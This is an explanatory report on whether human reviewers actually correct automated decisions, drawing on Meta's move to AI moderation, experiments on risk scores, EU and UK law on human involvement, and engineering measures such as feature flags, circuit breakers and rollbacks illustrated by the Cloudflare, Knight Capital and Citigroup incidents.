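In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside contractors for moderation and more on advanced AI systems. These contractors included reviewers from companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said it would deploy the new systems once they consistently did better than its existing methods, and that people would still make the most complex and high-impact decisions.

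By June, language models had taken over about half of this year's requests for human review at Meta, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Human reviewers still usually handled appeals. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) cites a similar figure of 50% from the company itself. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review work by the end of the year, but only for specific content formats. Despite Hutchinson's headline, this is not a plan to dismiss 90% of the staff.

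Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told the Guardian in November that the change had been "a mess". They described teams with half or two-thirds of their former staff and AI systems that missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts they shouldn't have. They also said that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. This matters more when fewer people review posts before removal, because more errors are left for appeals to catch.

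Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average over all posts depends mostly on common languages and easy cases, and it can improve while decisions in Slovak or about satire get worse. The 13% is also relative to Meta's human reviewers, so if they were often wrong, the new systems could still make many mistakes.

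## Whether human reviewers correct the machine's errors

Human review helps only if reviewers notice and correct the machine's wrong decisions and leave the right ones alone. Researchers have measured how well people do this, but more often with risk scores and medical images than with removed posts or filtered mail.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. If a moderator must approve each removal, nothing comes down while she is away, whereas software that removes each post after an hour unless she objects will keep removing posts without her. An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts approval and veto on neighbouring levels, as if they differed only in degree.

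Suppose the moderator gets 1,000 proposed removals, 50 of them mistaken, and approves them all. The platform can truthfully state that a person approved each removal, but all 50 mistakes go through. A colleague who approves nothing, but notices that a faulty rule is deleting recipes and stops it, has done far more to correct the system's errors. Baum and Laux would count only the colleague as an overseer, because they require an overseer to be prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks.

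The person whose clicks keep a process running is often also the one expected to question it. That person may lose the distance needed to do so, so Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent also check the overall pattern of decisions.

Automation bias can lead a moderator to leave a scam advert up because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission), or to remove an obvious joke because the software did flag it (an error of commission). People can also make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*, and ignore good advice after seeing the machine get something wrong.

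### Corrections minus new mistakes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, fixes 40% of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions. That corrects 20 errors and creates 19 new ones, so the number of errors falls from 50 to 49.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the system already was:

| Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors fixed (40%) | Sound decisions spoiled (2%) | Result of the review |
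|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | About 20 | About 12 more errors |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 1 fewer error |
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 22 fewer errors |

This reviewer fixes as many errors as they introduce when the system gets about 4.8% of its decisions wrong. If engineers lower the error rate further and the reviewer performs as before, the reviewer will introduce more errors than they fix. Sending reviewers only the uncertain cases helps because errors make up a larger share of what they see.

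If both kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer improves the results only when more than half of the decisions they overturn were wrong. In the first example, 20 of the 39 overturned decisions were wrong. The reviewer therefore needs to be more accurate than the machine only on the decisions they overturn. The moderator who approves everything leaves the results unchanged, while a careless reviewer of a very accurate system would make them worse.

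### People with a risk score

Two experiments in 2019 tested whether people know when to disagree with an algorithm. Many American courts use software to estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial will be arrested again or fail to appear in court. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online to estimate this risk for 25 real defendants each, based on their profiles. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew which of them had been arrested again or failed to appear.

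Participants without the algorithm's estimate had a false positive rate of 17.7%, where a false positive was a high-risk prediction for someone who caused no trouble. Seeing the estimate lowered the rate to 14.8%, but the algorithm alone had a rate of 10.1%, so participants would have done better to copy it. Only 10 of the 156 participants who described their method had followed the algorithm completely, and that group had the best average results.

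The participants also couldn't tell how well they or the algorithm were doing. More confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to its accuracy on the cases they saw. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than unaided people's, its upward influence on participants' estimates was 25.9% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. People can therefore add their own bias when using a score that its designers had checked for fairness.

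Later that year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting the advice. They had 1,156 people judge defendants and 732 judge loan applications. The best method was to have people make their own estimate first, then show them the algorithm's and let them revise. On a scale where unaided people score 0 and the algorithm scores 1, people who were simply shown the advice scored 0.46 for defendants and 0.68 for loans. Those who made their own estimate first scored 0.60 and 0.82. Estimating first also greatly reduced the racial difference in how much the algorithm raised people's estimates.

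Participants who were shown which facts had raised or lowered the algorithm's estimate were no more accurate than those shown only the estimate. Telling participants the outcome after each case made them less accurate. Many began to answer 0% or 100% after seeing that a defendant either did or didn't offend, although a 30% risk can be the right estimate for someone who later offends. Participants could not reliably judge how accurate the algorithm was under any of these methods.

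These participants were not judges, and they earned a few dollars for a short task. The algorithm also wasn't very strong. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, it ranked the first as riskier about two times in three. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, judges frequently override such scores, and one recent study found that some judges did better than the algorithm. So some judges know when to disagree with a score, though the average judge may not.

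### Call screeners who overrode a faulty score

Some of the best evidence that review can work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with public services. For some reports, the tool treated parts of those records as zero by mistake and showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners saw and the decisions they made.

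Reports with the same displayed score did not have the same chance of an investigation, so the screeners were not simply following the tool. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent on for investigation almost 60% of those whose score was too low, against about 30% of the rest, without seeing the correct score. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the underscored reports sent on, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners had therefore found real problems that the displayed score understated.

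Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The tool labelled some high-scoring reports "mandatory", so a screener needed a supervisor's approval to turn them down. Screeners investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, which means they corrected for the error only a little. Some of the 57% probably deserved an investigation anyway, because of what the caller had said.

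The screeners did take the tool into account. Reports that deserved the "mandatory" label had a 58% chance of an investigation before the tool arrived and a 71% chance afterwards.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. The screeners heard the call, and they had time to look up the original records, which still showed the correct history where the tool had read zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. The researchers couldn't test these reasons separately. A screener hired in 2018, who had never worked without the tool, might have trusted it more.

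### When people add something to the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

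The average hides two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. One of the pooled studies found both patterns with the same kind of participants and the same screen layout:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
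| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves rather than the AI. Someone who knows birds recognises the photos the AI got wrong, while someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one overrides the AI more or less at random. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

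*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", goes too far in concluding that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss is relative to the AI working alone, and people with the AI's help were still 14 percentage points better at spotting fake reviews than people without it. But giving a human the final say does become harder to defend on grounds of accuracy as the AI gets better than the reviewer. Most of the systems in these experiments are now several generations old, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If Meta's new moderation systems really make 13% fewer mistakes than its reviewers, having those reviewers check every decision could make the results worse, unless they are unusually good at picking which ones to change.

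More recent experiments show that experts also give up correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then received an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved them across an important cut-off of 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. These counts depend on how often the AI was wrong, so a more accurate tool might have done more good than harm. Time pressure didn't change how often experts accepted wrong advice (about 7%), but it made the resulting errors larger.

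The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. Many review screens require extra work to correct an error. A moderator can often approve a decision with one click but has to choose a reason and write a note to reverse it.

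It isn't certain how far these findings apply to people who review decisions for a living. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The Allegheny study is valuable partly because the screeners were doing their ordinary jobs.

### Cigna's doctors and YouTube's moderators

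ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments the company would pay for. Claims that didn't match went to a doctor, who could sign off on rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

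Company procedure required the doctors' signature, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It replied that the software only matched codes and didn't use AI, that it paid most of the claims it checked automatically, and that the checks took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. The last point is true, but a patient whose claim is rejected may still have to pay the bill. Cigna also didn't explain in its reply what the doctors' signatures were for. A doctor couldn't exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, and if the rejections didn't require any, the list had already determined the outcome and the signature only made it look like a doctor's decision. ProPublica's figures don't show how many of the rejections were wrong.

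YouTube's software normally flagged suspicious videos for people to judge. In March 2020, when the pandemic sent many of these reviewers home, YouTube let the software remove more videos before a person had reviewed them. The company said it had chosen to remove too many videos rather than leave more harmful ones up.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6.1 million | About 11.4 million |
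| Videos reinstated after an appeal | About 41,000 | About 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | About 25% | About 50% |

YouTube reinstated about 7 of every 1,000 removed videos in the first period and 14 in the second. This suggests that its reviewers had been stopping many mistakes before they took effect. But YouTube had also decided to remove a wider range of videos, which would have produced more mistakes even with every reviewer at work, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much of the increase came from having fewer reviewers. By September the company was returning more decisions to people.

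### Does a reviewer excuse a faulty system?

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiments with Chen, later argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require it. They rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he found little evidence for it. If the assumption is false, the reviewer protects nobody, but the promise of a reviewer reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's maker can blame the clerk who approved the decision. Green called such policies "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". Wilson and colleagues, who quote this description, call the misleading use of "human in the loop" *humanwashing*, by analogy with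 greenwashing.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the choice and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review both.

Other researchers reply that bad oversight is a design problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that draws on fields from computer science to law, holds that oversight works when errors are detectable, overseers can identify them and the available interventions have an effect. An organisation can improve all three conditions. The Allegheny screeners also show that people can sometimes catch a machine's errors, even when overriding it takes a supervisor's approval.

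The two positions are fairly close, since Green's proposal would allow any oversight that had passed a test. They differ over what to do before that test. A company that assumes its reviewers are helping, and promises to improve the design later, may be running a process like Cigna's without knowing it. An operator can find out whether its own reviewers help by counting how many errors they fix and how many sound decisions they wrongly change, but few operators publish those numbers. Green's objection is strong wherever nobody has counted, but it doesn't follow that removing the reviewers would help, since YouTube's software made mistakes with or without them.

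### What helps reviewers

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own conduct (which excludes being exhausted or drunk), and the intention to do the job properly. These requirements are easy to accept, but there is less evidence about how to meet them.

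Most obviously, reviewers need time. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to focus on borderline grades. Extra time may therefore help more if reviewers can decide how to use it.

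In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people improved on the AI mainly at tasks they were better at, so a reviewer's skill matters. But working with a machine can erode that skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) links this to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and having them keep up the underlying skill.

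Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the machine. The Allegheny screeners could hear the call and open the records. A moderator who sees only a post's score and a highlighted phrase has little chance of finding an error in either, but one who sees the whole conversation might notice that the "threat" is a song lyric.

In Green and Chen's second experiment, reviewers did best when they made their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer. A platform could arrange this by hiding the score and the proposed action until the moderator has chosen an action. This takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through each case from the beginning. An operator that can't do this for every case could do it for a random sample and check how often these judgements differ from those made after seeing the machine's answer.

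Another method is to plant known errors in the queue. People miss rare things partly because they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback improved people's performance when targets became rare again. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check.

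This evidence comes from searching images and may not fully apply to judging posts. But an operator can also use planted cases to measure how well its reviewers do. If it mixes in 100 decisions it knows are wrong and 100 it knows are right, it can see how often reviewers fix errors and how often they overturn correct decisions. It should tell them about clear mistakes afterwards. Feedback did harm in Green and Chen's experiment, but participants there were told how uncertain events turned out, which doesn't show whether an estimate was reasonable.

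### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Sending a message to the spam folder will rarely have a significant enough effect to be covered.

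As Article 22 of the GDPR is worded, a company could escape it by adding a clerk who clicks "approve". Baum and Laux criticise the article for this reason, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that most AI systems fall outside it. European data protection authorities had already tried to close this gap in guidelines from 2018. They hold that the review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023, when it found that the human involvement Uber described in deactivating drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

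The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. After the ruling, a company can't be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having a person at another company give final approval. The court didn't define how strongly a lender must draw on the score, so someone will have to examine how often lenders depart from it.

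Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, now puts the test into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act also relaxed the limits on such decisions. Companies can generally make them if they inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result, unless the decisions involve sensitive data, such as health records.

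Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets a more direct rule for social media. Platforms must have suitably qualified staff supervise how they handle users' complaints, and may not decide those complaints by automated means alone, though they may automate the original removal.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with whether oversight works. Companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux think Article 14 may protect people better than merely having a clerk present, because it requires an overseer who is equipped to intervene. But awareness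 of automation bias may not reduce it much.

Article 14 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring software, credit scoring and some medical devices. Ordinary spam filters and video feeds aren't among them. Most high-risk systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which the European Parliament and the member states backed in 2026. It moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

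Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. When a reviewer keeps finding the same error, someone needs to have that power, because correcting individual cases doesn't prevent the system from repeating the error.

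## How operators stop, roll back or replace a system

Operators rarely have to shut down a whole system to stop a repeated error. They can turn off the part that fails, return to a version that worked, or slow the system down while engineers look for the cause.

### Five ways to stop

A *feature flag* is a setting that a program checks while it runs to decide whether to use one of its functions. If a video app's autoplay goes wrong, an engineer can set its flag to "off" and leave the rest of the app running. A *rollback* replaces the current model or program with an earlier version. A *circuit breaker* is a program that monitors for signs of failure and cuts off the failing part without waiting for a person. A *rate limit* caps how many actions a system may take in a given time, such as 1,000 deleted messages a minute. A *full stop* shuts down the whole system.

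| Measure | What it stops | Typical speed | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | One function | Seconds, once someone decides | Whatever the function has already done |
| Rollback | The current version | Minutes if the old version is ready to load, otherwise hours | Scores that the faulty version stored |
| Circuit breaker | Requests to a failing part | Seconds or minutes after the trouble starts | Requests already under way |
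| Rate limit | Actions above the cap | Immediately, if the cap is already in place | The fault, at a slower pace |
| Full stop | Everything | Seconds to stop, often hours to restart | A growing queue of work |

None of these measures undoes what the system has already done. If a filter has queued 5,000 messages for deletion and a separate program empties the queue, that program will delete them even after an engineer has turned the filter off. X stores its feed's scores for three minutes, so after a rollback some users could briefly see posts in the faulty model's order unless engineers also cleared the stored scores. Copies on phones can last longer, because an app may keep using a downloaded model or list of videos until it next connects.

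Stopping a system completely also creates a backlog. If a mail service receives 10,000 messages a minute and can process 12,000, a half-hour stop leaves 300,000 messages waiting. After restarting, the service can clear only 2,000 of them a minute on top of the new mail, so it needs two and a half hours to catch up.

### How a circuit breaker works

Software circuit breakers and their states are named after their electrical counterparts. Requests pass through a closed breaker, as current flows through a closed circuit.

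1. **Closed.** The breaker lets requests through and counts the failures. With the default settings in SmallRye's *Circuit Breaker*, a component for Java programs, it tracks the last 20 requests and trips if half of them fail.
2. **Open.** The breaker rejects every request immediately, so the program that sent it can use a fallback instead of waiting. A timer also starts, which SmallRye sets to five seconds. According to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the wait allows time to fix the problem.
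3. **Half-open.** When the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few requests through as a trial. If they succeed, it closes. If any of them fails, it opens again.

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker* describes a version of the breaker that trips only if enough failures occur within a set interval, so a few failures scattered over a week do not trip it. *Circuit breaker pattern*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends that administrators also be able to open or close a breaker by hand.

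These breakers count requests that fail outright, for example because no answer arrives in time. But a spam filter that misfiles every school newsletter still answers on time, so it would not trip the breaker. The operator needs a signal that reflects wrong verdicts.

### Choosing the trip level for a spam filter

One such signal is how often users press "not spam". Suppose they normally do so about 20 times a minute and correct one misfiled message in ten. Within minutes of a new model going into service, the corrections triple to 60 a minute. The filter is now misfiling about 600 messages a minute instead of 200.

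Even when nothing is wrong, the count varies by chance. If the corrections are independent of each other, three possible settings would work out like this:

| The breaker trips at | False alarms | Delay after corrections triple |
|---|---|---|
| 30 corrections in one minute | About 31 a day | Under 1 minute |
| 40 corrections in one minute | About one every 13 days | About 1 minute |
| 400 corrections in ten minutes | Practically none | About 5 minutes |

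The first setting is useless because the breaker would be open for much of the day. To choose between the other two, the operator must compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a delay. Suppose a false alarm switches the filter to an older model for an hour, which lets through 3,000 extra spam messages. Graham thought losing a real message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam, so this is about as bad as misfiling 300 real messages. During a real fault, the slower setting takes four more minutes to respond, which misfiles another 1,600 real messages. So the faster setting is better if real faults occur more often than about once every ten weeks.

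Once the breaker has tripped, the older model files the mail. A five-second wait may be enough for an overloaded server, but it won't repair a badly trained model, so the trial should start only after engineers have changed something. The trial also has to last longer, because users would probably make no corrections in five seconds. When the repaired model handles 1% of the mail, users should correct it about 12 times an hour if it works and 36 times if it doesn't, so an hour is usually enough to tell the difference.

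In practice, user corrections are a less reliable signal. Many people check their spam folder in the evening or never, so a fault that starts at three in the morning may not show up in the corrections for hours. Misclassifying a single mass mailing can produce a burst of corrections even when the filter is otherwise working. Spammers with enough accounts could also press "not spam" on their own messages to trip the breaker. An operator can also measure the share of all mail that the filter sends to spam. That share changes as soon as the filter does, but it also rises during a real wave of spam.

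### Finding out what to roll back

A rollback is quick only if engineers know what to roll back. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a learned model to score how likely each visit is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file that lists its signals. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to all its machines to respond quickly to new attacks.

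*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The model normally used about 60 signals, and the software had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit. The software crashed instead of keeping the old file, and many websites showed error pages. An older version of the software didn't crash but gave every visit a score of zero, so customers' rules for blocking bots turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors.

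An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because the database was only partly updated, so some rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time.

By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the cause. At 14:24, after almost three hours of diagnosis and preparation, they stopped sending out new versions and confirmed that an old one worked. By 14:30 they had installed it everywhere. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

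Prince promised more switches that could turn off single features across the whole network. Seventeen days later, an existing switch of this kind caused another outage. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers used it to turn off an internal testing tool they didn't need at the time. They had used the switch before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never applied it to this type of rule. Doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years, and websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for 25 minutes.

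### Releasing a change to a few users first

The testing tool's "off" setting reached every server within seconds. That same morning, Cloudflare's engineers were making another change by *gradual release*, in which a new version goes first to a small share of users or machines and spreads further only if it causes no problems there.

In the earlier spam filter example, the faulty model misfiles an extra 400 messages a minute if every user gets it, but only 4 if 1% of users do. Operators take longer to notice the fault at 1%, because there are fewer corrections to count, but an hour at that level misfiles only 240 extra messages, fewer than one minute with every user.

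By spring 2026 Cloudflare had extended gradual release to most of its settings and data files, including the kind that caused the November outage. A program monitors each release and rolls it back if errors increase. In one service, free customers get new versions first, which protects paying customers but could miss faults in functions that only paying customers use. That service went through more than 50 releases in one week, so gradual release doesn't have to slow development.

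A trial on a small first group can also miss a fault that affects a rare language or appears only under full load. A trial of a few hours won't reveal slow effects, such as the weeks of extra viewing that followed the Chinese sleep campaign. A gradual release is also risky when attackers move fast. If a filter has learned to recognise a new phishing message but runs for only 1% of users on its first day, the other 99% have no protection from that message that day.

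### What takes over

Rolling back to an older model usually changes less for users than other fallbacks do. But the older model needs the same kind of data as the newer one, so it may also fail if the data is faulty. A spam filter can also fall back on a simple rule, such as a block list, but new spammers will then get through.

An operator who switches off a feed's recommendation system can show everyone a stored list of the most popular items. This takes little computing power, though it ignores individual taste. Showing the newest posts from the accounts each user follows needs no predictions either, but a user who follows nobody sees an empty page. People can do the system's work by hand only if there isn't much of it.

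If no fallback is available, the system can *fail open*, letting everything through, or *fail closed*, letting nothing through. A mail filter delivers phishing messages if it fails open and holds up hospital letters if it fails closed. Cloudflare's rule since the outages is to use the last version known to work or, if there isn't one, to fail in whichever way does less harm. If its bot model failed again in the same way, visitors would reach the websites without a current bot check.

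Someone has to maintain the fallback while it isn't in use. A popularity list that nobody has updated for two months will contain old news and deleted videos. Older models also go out of date, as the German news site's algorithm did when it stopped receiving new data.

Operators also need to test the fallback and practise the switch to it. Cloudflare's engineers reach their own systems through Cloudflare's security products, so an outage could lock them out of the tools they need to end it. The company set up backup access for 18 important services and held a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

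A fallback system must be able to handle the full load. A newest-first feed that normally serves the 2% of users who chose it gets 50 times as many requests when it has to serve everyone. It may then fail as well, unless the operator has tested it at that load or can move users over in stages.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital made trades by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million on them, or roughly $10 million for each minute. The fault lay in ordinary code and had nothing to do with machine learning. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out the causes in a settlement order, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault developed over nine years:

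1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had traded enough shares.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the traded shares and didn't retest Power Peg. Without the count, the function no longer stopped when an order was complete.
3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg.
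4. On 1 August orders with this flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

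Knight had no procedure for halting the trading system when it malfunctioned, so engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they rolled back the seven servers that were working correctly by removing the new code, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

Gradual release hadn't caught the problem either. Knight installed the new code in stages over several days, but the trading programme it was for didn't start until 1 August, so the early stages couldn't show how the servers would handle its orders. A second technician might have noticed the missed server. An automatic check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones could have stopped the faulty trading within seconds. If the losses built up at a steady rate, even a stop after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

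### What trading rules require

American brokers already had to have such limits. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital limits and orders that look like mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

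The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but the SEC concluded that Knight should have given its engineers clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

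Since 3 January 2018, an EU regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Without this information, they would have to stop all their algorithms to stop a faulty one.

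*Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, allows a trading firm to combine switches and procedures instead of connecting everything to one button, as long as a single decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any chosen part of them. Exchanges need a kill function too. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), in the FCA Handbook, requires them to use it when, for example, a member asks for help because it can't delete its own orders.

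A kill function cancels only orders that haven't yet gone through. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have owned the shares it had bought by then. The American limits instead reject an order before it reaches the market.

### How well the trading controls have worked

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a trader's mistake at Citigroup's London business. On 2 May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to it:

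| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Order entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Blocked before trading began | $255 billion |
| Sent to a trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped most of the order. The algorithm also limited the rate of selling by spreading the sales over the day. Even so, the $1.4 billion of sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad index of European shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

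The controls that depended on people did much worse. One window listed 711 warnings for the trader, but only the first 18 lines were visible. Of the 711 warnings, 65 were *hard blocks*, which a trader can't override, and the rest were *soft blocks*, which a trader can dismiss. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks without having to scroll down.

The team that normally monitored such trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't react to 284 alerts. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, another British regulator, a separate team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 notices about suspended orders. The trader took 14 minutes in all to notice the mistake and cancel the order, and the separate team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after that.

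Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets of shares above a certain total value since 2013. The same block on the London desk would have prevented this, but London didn't have one. Citigroup also tested its systems one at a time, without testing how an order moved through all of them. The two regulators fined it about £62 million.

Evidence from the wider industry is more encouraging. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms and found that all had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But some hadn't made clear who was responsible for those controls, and some tested their algorithms against too few market conditions. Two firms had to give the regulator formal assurances, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review relied mainly on firms' self-assessments, documents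 and meetings, so it is better evidence that the controls exist than that they would work in an emergency.

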